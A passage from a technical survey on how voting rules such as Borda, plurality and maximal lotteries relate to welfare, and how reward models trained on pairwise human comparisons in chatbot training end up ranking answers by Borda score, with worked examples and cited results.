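|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C, B, D, A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| D, B, A, C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

B wins under Borda. But if each person's utility is 1 for their first choice and 0 for everything else, B has a welfare of 0, while A, C and D each have a welfare of 1. The ratio of the best welfare to B's is infinite, and these utilities satisfy all three restrictions.

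The same ballots also fit utilities that make B the best choice. If utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, B's expected welfare is 1.8 and each rival's is 1.4. B is therefore the right choice for someone who trusts that estimate, but not for someone who wants protection against every set of utilities that fits the ballots.

Under unit-sum utilities, plurality has distortion at most m², where m is the number of options. With n people, the winner has at least n/m first places. A first choice is worth at least 1/m, because it is worth no less than any other option and each person's utilities add up to 1. The winner's welfare is therefore at least n/m², while no option's welfare can exceed n. Ebadian and colleagues report that no deterministic rule has distortion that grows more slowly than order m².

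The worst-case approach favors plurality over Borda, even though plurality ignores everything below first place. *Distortion of AI Alignment* treats this kind of recommendation as a drawback of the approach. The bound is also very loose. With 100 options, it allows the best option to have 10,000 times the welfare of the winner.

### What a lottery can guarantee

Suppose half the people rank A first and half rank B first, and a rule chooses A. A's supporters might be indifferent between all m options while B's supporters care only about B, in which case B would give m + 1 times as much welfare as A. A coin toss between the two would give at least half of the best possible welfare on average.

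Boutilier and colleagues extend this idea with the harmonic scores of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their rule first tosses a coin. On heads it picks an option uniformly at random, and on tails it picks one with a probability proportional to its total harmonic score. For unit-sum utilities, the distortion is at most

2√(m(ln m + 1)).

The proof uses the fact that someone's k-th choice can't be worth more than 1/k, because the k − 1 options above it are worth at least as much. An option's harmonic score is therefore an upper limit on its welfare. If the best option has a high score, the second lottery picks it fairly often. If its score is low, its welfare is low too, and a uniformly random option is not much worse.

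With 100 options, the harmonic bound on distortion is 47. Picking an option uniformly at random guarantees a distortion of at most m, the number of options, because the options' average welfare is at least 1/m of the best option's. The harmonic bound is therefore better than the random-choice bound only when there are 15 or more options.

No lottery can do better than the order of √m. To prove this, Boutilier and colleagues divide the voters into √m equal groups, each with its own favourite. Any lottery gives some group's favourite a probability of at most 1/√m, and that group may care only about its favourite while everyone else is indifferent. Ebadian and colleagues give a rule that achieves this order for all three restrictions. The rule favours a set of options that represents as many voters as possible, because any large group it neglected might be the one that cares.

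Three people rank the options A, B, C; B, A, C; and A, C, B. A has the most first places and the most Borda points, but B can still provide 2.5 times as much total welfare. Hedging with the lowest-distortion lottery, which gives A a 59% chance and B a 41% chance, reduces the worst-case ratio to about 1.5. But a group might not accept a 41% chance of B to avoid an unlikely loss.

### How noisy choices reveal intensity

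All these results assume that people rank options exactly by utility. A gap of 0.001 then has the same effect on a ballot as a gap of 1. In the example where B wins despite providing no welfare, all three people rank B second even though they are indifferent between B and the two options below it.

People who hardly care between two options are unlikely to be so consistent. *Distortion of AI Alignment* assumes instead that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the utility gap g multiplied by a noise parameter β. Someone then prefers X to Y with probability

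1 / (1 + e^(−βg)).

A higher β means less noise. With the largest possible gap, people pick the better option 73% of the time if β = 1 and 99.3% if β = 5.

A large population now replaces the three people. A third of it values only A, a third only C and a third only D. With β = 5, A's supporters prefer A to B 99.3% of the time and everyone else chooses either with equal probability, so A beats B with 66% of the votes. C and D beat B by the same margin, so B comes last under Borda.

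B can still win if it is worth a little to everyone. With β = 5, it needs a utility of about 0.21, whereas A, C and D are each worth 0.33 on average, so choosing B reduces average utility by a factor of 1.6. With β = 50, B needs only 0.022, and the factor is 15. As β grows and the noise disappears, a tiny preference for B over the options below it is enough to give B almost every second place. Less noise therefore worsens the guarantee, because when choices are nearly deterministic, their frequencies no longer distinguish weak preferences from strong ones.

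The guarantees assume unlimited data, so noise in a finite sample can cause further welfare loss. If everyone prefers X to Y by 0.01, X's share of the votes is only 0.25 percentage points above half when β = 1. Reducing the standard error to the size of that margin takes about 40,000 comparisons. When β = 5, the margin is larger and about 1,600 comparisons are enough.

### Bounds for Borda

The bounds depend on a single quantity,

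k = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The ratio k is the slope of the choice curve at a gap of 0 divided by its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1. A straight line would give k = 1, meaning no loss.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* proves that if each person compares only one pair, no rule can guarantee a distortion below k when there are many options. The proof uses populations like the earlier one, where every pair splits evenly even though A is worth 0.20 on average and every other option is worth 0.08. In that example, β is 5 and the ratio of those averages is 2.5. If people make more comparisons, the bound still applies to any rule that chooses an option with probability at most 1/m when that option loses all its two-way contests.

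For Borda, the paper proves an upper bound of k². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, prove one of 2k, which equals

β(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

| β | Wrong choices at the largest gap | Best possible guarantee, k | Borda: k² | Borda: 2k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 1.66 | 2.75 | 3.31 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 6.42 | 5.07 |
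| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The newer bound is much tighter when choices are fairly reliable, but the older one is tighter when β is below about 3.8. Neither bound depends on the number of options. For large β, Borda's distortion can come close to β, so there is little room to improve on 2k.

Alipour and Goyal's proof has a simple structure. Let W be the Borda winner, with average utility w, and let b be the average utility of the best option. If W beats the best option in their two-way contest, b is at most kw. Otherwise W must have made up for this defeat against the remaining options, whose average utility we can call y. Two things follow:

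1. W does at least as well against the remaining options as the best option does. W's utility can raise its win rate only by a limited amount, because the choice curve is never steeper than β/4. The best option's lead over the others, b − y, can therefore be at most kw.
2. W also wins at least half of its comparisons with the remaining options. If they were worth much more than W, this would be impossible, so y can be at most kw as well.

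Adding the two limits gives b ≤ 2kw.

The noise in the model can represent individual taste as well as error. Alipour and Goyal point out that we get the same rankings by adding an independent random amount to each of a person's utilities and then sorting the options. If these amounts are part of what the person values, they average out to the same constant for every option in a large population, so the welfare comparison barely changes.

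### Other rules under the same noise

Copeland's rule chooses the option that wins the most two-way contests. Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound of 2k on its distortion as on Borda's, although Copeland ignores the size of each victory and Borda can ignore a majority. They show that, for large β, Copeland's distortion can also come close to β.

Maximal lotteries achieve k. This rule picks a lottery over options such that no option would get more than half the votes, on average, against one drawn from the lottery. The best option therefore can't beat the lottery, and a bound on the welfare loss follows in one step. The argument for Borda takes two steps because the Borda winner may lose to the best option. Part of the difference comes from randomising. Alipour and Goyal prove that for rules that don't randomise and use only the results of two-way contests, rounded to a fixed precision,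 the distortion can come close to 5β/8 or more.

Plurality does far worse, because similar options split the vote. Suppose 1.7% of people value W at 1 and 100 other options at 0, and everyone else values W at 0 and the others at 1. With β = 5, W gets 1.02% of the first-place votes and each of the others gets 0.99%, so W wins although each of the others has 58 times its total utility. In general, plurality's distortion can grow in proportion to e^β or m, whichever is smaller. Picking a random voter's favourite can have a distortion close to m.

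Borda has no guarantee without noise, although plurality does. With noise, Borda has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of options, while plurality's gets worse as options are added, up to a limit exponential in β.

Borda's guarantee covers only the overall winner. *Distortion of AI Alignment* shows what can go wrong when that winner is unavailable. Suppose 2.5% of people value B at 1 and A and C at 0, while the rest value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. If β = 5 and nearly all comparisons involve C, B wins 3.1% of its comparisons and A wins 3.0%, so B has the higher Borda score. C would win easily if it were available, but when the choice is between A and B, Borda selects B, even though B's average value is 0.025 and A's is 0.195. In a direct contest with B, A would have won 71% of the votes.

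The loss can grow exponentially with β when the highest-scoring answers are unattainable. This can happen in AI training because developers keep a trained model close to its starting point. Maximal lotteries keep their guarantee of k if we apply them only to what is attainable.

### Average losses

Worst-case losses may be very rare. Borda maximises expected welfare when utilities are independent and uniform, and Boutilier and colleagues simulated how much welfare it still loses in that case. With 100 voters, the best option gave on average 0.36% more welfare than Borda's choice when there were ten options, and 0.27% more when there were 20. The difference never exceeded 10% in the 1,000 profiles they generated for each setting.

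Borda loses only 0.36% of welfare, but the possible gain is also small, since the best of ten options is only about 9% better than a random one. Borda's result is still good, because it avoids about 96% of the loss from choosing at random.

On the joke ratings, the average loss was 0.61% for Borda, 0.89% for harmonic scores, and 1.13% for giving one point to each of a person's top three jokes. This is better evidence than the simulations because the ratings came from real people, but it covers only one set of low-stakes options.

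Average losses can also be large. *Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) defines average distortion as the expected welfare of the best option divided by the expected welfare of the chosen one. It proves that for every ranking-based rule, some distribution of independent utilities makes this ratio grow in proportion to m, the number of options. Choosing at random never gives a ratio above m, so no ranking-based rule does much better than chance when each is judged on its worst distribution.

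Their proof assumes that strong preferences are extremely rare. Suppose 3,000 people rank 100 options, and each option has a 1 in 300,000 chance of being worth 1 to a given person and is otherwise worth 0. On average, only one person values an option at 1. That person ranks it first, but the other 2,999 people must also rank something first, so the ballots don't show who has the strong preference. The best a rule can do is choose the option with the most first places, which typically has about 1.5% of them. The expected welfare of the best option is about 40 times that of the chosen one.

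The ratio may overstate the harm, since only one person's satisfaction is lost, but that loss could matter most if the utilities represent something like a severe allergy. Asking each person how much they value just one option would solve most of the problem in this example. For utilities that are always 0 or 1, Caragiannis and Fehrs prove that one such question per person keeps the average distortion below a constant. For uniform utilities, the ratio is at most 2 even if the option is chosen at random.

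### Scores for an unknown distribution

In *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023), Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues study which scores to use when the distribution of utilities is unknown. They still assume that all utilities are independent draws from one distribution, and they look for a rule that does reasonably well on every profile.

With two options, majority vote is best for every distribution of utilities. With more options, no rule can guarantee any fixed share of the best expected welfare for all distributions of utilities between 0 and 1. Even if the distribution is symmetric, no rule can guarantee more than 58% of the best expected welfare.

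The proposed rule, binomial voting, gives the k-th place a score equal to the number of ways m coin tosses can produce at least k heads, where m is the number of options. With four options the scores are 15, 11, 5 and 1, or 1, 0.71, 0.29 and 0 after rescaling, close to Borda. With ten options the rescaled scores are 1, 0.99, 0.95, 0.83, 0.62, 0.38, 0.17, 0.05, 0.01 and 0, so most of the difference is between the upper and lower halves of the ranking.

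Each coin toss represents whether a utility is above the median of the distribution. The chance that the k-th highest of a person's m utilities is above the median equals the chance of at least k heads in m tosses. Binomial voting therefore chooses the option that we expect the most people to value above the median. If the median is ν, the rule achieves at least ν/2 times the best expected welfare. For uniform utilities, this guarantee is 25%.

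That guarantee is weak, because an option picked at random also has an expected utility of at least ν/2, since at least half of all utilities are at or above the median ν. Binomial voting should usually do better because it uses the ballots, but the theorem doesn't show by how much. Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that Borda stays nearly optimal for every distribution sufficiently close to uniform, whereas the best rule for some other distributions can fail badly if the distribution changes slightly.

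### Which assumptions resemble real feedback

The verdict on Borda depends mainly on how utilities give rise to rankings and on which utilities we consider possible.

| Assumption | Borda's loss | Best that any rule can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rankings, any unit-sum utilities | Unlimited | Order of m², or √m with a lottery |
| Noisy choices, any utilities from 0 to 1, unlimited data | At most a factor of 2k or k², whichever is smaller | A factor of k, for one comparison per person |
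| Exact rankings, independent uniform utilities | Under 1% on average in simulations | The same, since Borda maximises expected welfare |
| Exact rankings, independent and very rare strong preferences | Grows with m on average | Also grows with m |

Comparisons of AI answers are closest to the second row. People choose inconsistently, especially between answers they value about equally, and developers can collect many comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* suggests gauging β by asking how often someone would prefer the worst possible answer to the best. If the rate is 1%, β is about 4.6. The best possible guarantee is then 2.3, and Borda's is 4.7. Both figures are worst-case limits, and typical losses are probably much smaller.

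But the guarantee holds only if indifferent people choose at random. If they share a bias, the loss can again be unlimited. In the population where a third value only A, a third only C and a third only D, B comes last because in each comparison with B, a third of people prefer the other answer and the rest are indifferent. Suppose B is the longest answer, and people who are indifferent between two answers tend to pick the longer one. With β = 5, B wins under Borda once they do so about 75% of the time, although it is worth nothing to anyone. More data would not correct this, because the indifferent people all lean the same way.

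The model also gives everyone the same β and the same range of utilities. Someone who answers carelessly, or whose range from 0 to 1 covers only trivial differences, counts as much as someone for whom the choice is serious. Voters may consider an election ballot for weeks, so it is likely to contain less noise than a quick comparison, and the second row fits it less well.

The last two rows assume that all utilities are independent draws from the same distribution, which Gonczarowski and colleagues consider the main limitation of their work. Rare but strong preferences do occur in practice, for example when an answer contains a medical error that matters greatly to the few people it affects. In such cases, the loss depends more on whether anyone asks those people how much is at stake than on the choice between Borda and another score vector.

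## What training on pairwise comparisons does with rank scores

Companies that train chatbots on human feedback rarely compute Borda scores. They use people's choices between pairs of answers to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a number, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards. With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, the rewards put the answers in the same order as their Borda scores. But the gaps between rewards differ from the gaps between Borda scores, and the chatbot's training depends on the gaps between rewards.

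### Fitting the reward

Developers usually fit the rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person picks X over Y with probability σ(r(X) − r(Y)), where r(X) and r(Y) are the two rewards and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). When someone does pick X, the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

ln(1 + e^(−(r(X) − r(Y)))).

When X's reward is 1 higher than Y's, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks X and 1.31 if they pick Y. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all recorded choices.

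### Why the order is Borda's

Suppose we have unlimited comparisons of the answers to one prompt, every pair comes up equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any number. Let P be the share of people who prefer X to Y, and let g be the reward gap r(X) − r(Y). The average loss on this pair is

−P ln σ(g) − (1 − P) ln(1 − σ(g)).

If we raise r(X) slightly, this loss changes at the rate σ(g) − P, the predicted win rate minus the actual one. Raising r(X) therefore reduces the loss on pairs where the model predicts too few wins for X and increases it where the model predicts too many. At the minimum these effects cancel out, so for every answer X:

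average predicted win rate of X = average actual win rate of X.

The right-hand side is X's normalised Borda score. Individual predictions can still be wrong, as long as the errors for each answer add up to zero.

To show that the order matches too, we can add a comparison of each answer with itself, which counts as half a win on both sides of the equation. The left-hand side is then f(r(X)), where f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(Y)) over all answers Y, including X. Because f is the same for every answer and always increases with t, an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

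The argument requires the loss to have a minimum, but if everyone prefers X to every other answer, the loss keeps falling as r(X) grows. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add a small penalty on squared rewards, which guarantees a finite solution, and prove that the order still matches Borda's.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation between average win rates to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All four assumed that win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) came closest to the modern theorem, which drops this assumption. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the theorem to chatbot training, where the assumption often fails because annotators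 want different things.

Borda is provably the only positional scoring rule that we can compute from pairwise win rates. Suppose one person ranks three options X, Y, Z and another ranks them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits one to one, as it would if the rankings were Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y. A rule that doesn't score the middle place exactly halfway between first and last would give Y a different score from X and Z in the first case, and X a different score from Y and Z in the second. We can't compute those scores from win rates, because the win rates are the same in both cases. Someone who thinks utilities are exponential, and therefore wants unequal steps between ranks, needs to know people's whole rankings.

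### A majority favourite that comes second

Take the eight people from an earlier example, five of whom rank A, B, C and three B, C, A. Minimising the loss gives these rewards, with C's set to 0:

| Answer | Average win rate | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.625 | 1.37 |
| B | 0.6875 | 1.57 |
| C | 0.1875 | 0 |

B gets the highest reward, although five of the eight people prefer A. The predictions for the individual pairs show how this happens:

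| Contest | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 37.5% | 54.8% |
| B against C | 100% | 82.7% |
| A against C | 62.5% | 79.8% |

No set of three rewards fits all three win rates. The best fit underestimates how often B beats C and compensates by overestimating how often B beats A.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with favourite colours, in which training favours red although three of five people prefer blue, and calls the result counterintuitive. Halpern and colleagues more neutrally describe Borda as favouring answers that many people find acceptable over divisive ones, which can produce a good compromise or a bland chatbot.

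### Spacing

In the eight-person example, the rewards are spaced almost like the Borda scores, with A's lead over C about seven times B's lead over A on both scales. The spacings don't always match. If a prompt has only two answers and a share P of people prefer the first, the difference in Borda scores is 2P − 1, while the reward gap is ln(P/(1 − P)).

| Share who prefer the first answer | Difference in Borda scores | Reward gap |
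|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |

Near-unanimous preferences produce very large reward gaps, even if everyone's preference is slight. This wouldn't matter for picking the best answer to a single prompt, which requires only the order. But developers train a chatbot to maximise its average reward over many prompts, and improving its answer to one prompt can make its answers to others worse. The size of the gaps then determines which improvement training favours.

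Suppose one change to a chatbot replaces its answer to one prompt with an answer that 99% of people prefer. Another change replaces its answers to eight prompts with answers that 60% prefer. The first change adds 4.60 to the total reward and the second adds 3.24, so training favours the first. Adding up differences in Borda scores favours the second, by 1.6 to 0.98. Neither total measures welfare, since both depend only on how many people prefer each answer.

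Spacing also affects how often the chatbot gives each answer. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the chatbot close to its starting point. In the ideal case, the trained chatbot gives an answer with a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(λ × reward),

where a larger λ means a weaker penalty. If A, B and C start out equally likely in the eight-person example, λ = 1 gives B a probability of 49% and A 41%. With λ = 10, B gets 87% and A 13%. Halpern and colleagues warn that training can magnify small errors in the reward in this way.

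### The reference set becomes a distribution

So far, we have assumed that every pair comes up equally often. In practice, the answers usually come from a language model that produces some more often than others. If we sample both answers in each pair independently from the same distribution, the theorem still holds, but an answer's Borda score becomes the probability that it beats an answer sampled from that distribution, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

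Let w be the probability of drawing C in the eight-person example. A beats B by 5 votes to 3, which gives A an advantage of 1/8 in comparisons with either of those two answers. In comparisons with C, B wins every time and A wins 5/8 of the time, an advantage of 3/8 for B. A's lead over B is therefore

(1 − w)/8 − 3w/8 = 1/8 − w/2.

B leads A by 0.042 when w = 1/3. They tie at w = 1/4, and A leads by 0.075 at w = 0.1. Everyone's preferences are the same in all three cases, and C is still on the list. If C is a mistake that a better language model makes less often, using that model to generate the answers could be enough to put A first. The weights that make training robust to clones work by changing this distribution.

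The mix of people matters in the same way as the mix of answers, because a group's influence depends on how many comparisons it contributes. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) derives a share of the data above which the learned order matches one group's order. With three answers, two thirds is always enough. If the five people who prefer A supplied 70% of the comparisons instead of 62.5%, A would get the highest reward. With more answers the threshold can be higher, because a minority can rank more answers between the two that the groups disagree about.

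Lin and Brown tested an unbalanced dataset on simulated robots, with one group of simulated users supplying ten times as many comparisons as the others. The reward model still scored safe behaviour, which all the users preferred, above unsafe behaviour. But it scored the larger group's preferred behaviour well above the smaller group's.

### Comparing the best of several answers

Developers often draw N answers, pick the best and pair it with one of the others, rather than comparing two randomly drawn answers. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a reward model learns from such pairs if everyone agrees on how good the answers are.

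They start with a version in which the rejected answer is a separate random draw. The learned reward is then the logarithm of how much more often an answer appears as the chosen one than as the rejected one, plus a constant. Let F be the share of possible answers that are worse than X. For X to be the best of N, the other N − 1 answers must all be worse, which has probability F^(N−1) if no single answer is common. The learned reward is therefore approximately

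(N − 1) ln F.

If the rejected answer is instead the worst of N separate draws, the reward becomes (N − 1) ln(F/(1 − F)). Since F is the normalised Borda score over the distribution of answers, both rewards are rank scores, with steps that depend on how the developer built the pairs. For N = 4, they look like this relative to the median answer:

| Share of answers that are worse | Best against a random answer | Best against the worst answer |
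|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.0 | 13.8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −4.8 | −6.6 |

People's preferences and the order of the rewards are the same in both columns, but moving from the 90% row to the 99% row adds 0.3 to the reward in one and 7.2 in the other. A chatbot that maximises the first reward gains little from turning a good answer into an excellent one, while a chatbot that maximises the second gains a lot.

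In practice, the chosen and rejected answers usually come from the same batch, so the better answer always wins. The reward gaps then have no finite best value unless something limits them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the gaps are limited, the learned gaps approach those of the simpler versions as N grows.

The score gap between two answers also grows with the share of possible answers that lie between them. In a test on safety data, reward models became more accurate when the training answers included more low-scoring ones, and less accurate when they included more high-scoring ones. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to mediocre answers lying between the harmful and acceptable ones that a safety model has to tell apart.

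A larger N makes the gaps bigger but leaves fewer comparisons among middling answers. In a test on general prompts, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 comparisons with N = 2 but required twice as many generated answers. A large N is therefore useful mainly when human judgments are scarce.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who made the comparison. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms poorer students a great deal.

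Even with hidden context, the Borda order generally matches the order of average utility if people's utilities vary around each answer's average in the same way for every answer, and independently between answers. Without this condition, training can rank the wrong answer first even if the majority is right about every pair. In one example, 60% of people get a utility of 10 from X and the rest get 0. Y gives 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the other 10%, who all get 0 from X. Z gives everyone 2.

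| Answer | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 0.60 |
| Y | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| Z | 2 | 0.25 |

X beats both rivals with 60% of the votes, but Y gets the highest reward because it beats Z with 90%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting such cases with distributional preference learning, in which the reward model assigns each answer a distribution over utilities instead of one number. One version learns the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and another learns probabilities for ten evenly spaced utility values. The predicted chance that X beats Y is the chance that a draw from X's distribution is higher than a draw from Y's. A wide distribution fits best when an answer often beats good rivals and also often loses to poor ones.

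They tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model could often predict the criterion from the prompt, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then scored 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer.

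| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
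| Ten values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions score each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution. The better one scores the harmful answer higher in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, and is only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. The improvement comes from using the 1st percentile, since the versions that use the mean do worse on jailbreaks than the standard model.

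A cautious score works here because the two criteria disagree mostly about answers that are helpful but harmful. It could make results worse where people disagree for other reasons. For example, users also disagree about whether the chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, so a cautious score might make the chatbot mention it even less.

The method can also show how much hidden context a dataset contains. When it models utility as a normal distribution, the answers account for 89% of the variation in utility in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the combined data. The version with ten values gives 63%, 53% and 41% for the same datasets. Both versions show a clear drop for the combined data, but their percentages differ so much that a single figure is hard to interpret. Neither version can distinguish populations with identical win rates, so the learned distributions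 don't solve the problem of unknown preference intensity.

### Majority labels

The match with Borda depends on keeping disagreement in the data. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers instead collect several judgments of each pair, keep only the majority's choice and treat the rest as noise. Every win rate then becomes 0 or 1, and an answer's average win rate is the share of its two-way contests that it wins. The reward model therefore ranks answers by Copeland's rule. In the eight-person example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A gets the highest reward.

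*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes reward-model training in general as akin to finding Copeland winners. That description fits training on majority labels, but by the theorem, training on the individual judgments leads to Borda. Two developers with the same annotators can therefore get different winners if only one of them reduces the judgments to majority labels before training. Majority labels also treat a 5–3 split like a unanimous vote, which discards the little information about preference intensity that the win rates might contain.

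According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Jiancong Xiao and colleagues showed in 2025 that training also follows the majority if a single evaluator labels each pair. That label is trivially the majority of the labels for its pair, but it may differ from the majority view in the population. If we draw the evaluator at random from the eight people, the label has a 37.5% chance of favouring B over A.

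### When the reward model is too simple

The theorem also assumes that the reward model can give each answer any reward. Real reward models compute rewards from features of the answers, so changing one answer's reward changes others too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. It proves that training such a model with the Bradley–Terry loss, or many similar losses, can give answer A a lower reward than answer B even if everyone prefers A to B. Borda never does this, because if everyone prefers A to B, then A has at least as many wins as B over every other answer.

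Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the problem with one person and three answers. With numbers filled in, their example looks like this:

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | The person's utility | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The person's utility is half the first feature plus the second. We fit two weights whose squares must add up to 1, and the best fit is about 1.00 and 0.06. A linear reward could order all three answers correctly, but a large weight on the first feature raises the predicted probability that A beats both B and C. This reduces the loss more than correctly ordering B and C would, since their utilities differ only slightly. The learned reward therefore puts B above C, although the only person in the data prefers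 C.

In this example, the limit on the weights causes the failure. With several people, disagreement can have the same effect without an explicit limit, because training penalizes large reward gaps when some people choose the other way. The failure can also occur with only a few voters. Hollender and Kraiczy also treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, so an answer that is both more helpful and less harmful than another could still get a lower reward.

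A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help. The problem can provably occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of any fixed width whose weights have a suitable limit. For linear rewards, it provably can't occur, under suitable assumptions, if the compared answers differ by equal amounts and in all directions equally often. Developers could approximate this condition by choosing or reweighting the pairs.

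Using majority labels does not solve this problem. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only majority results and produces a linear reward can also violate a unanimous preference. They give another rule that respects unanimity and follows the majority whenever the majority preferences form a consistent order that a linear reward can reproduce. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that had fewer violations of both conditions than the linear Bradley–Terry model on synthetic and real data. Making the algorithm efficient for large numbers of answers remains an open problem.
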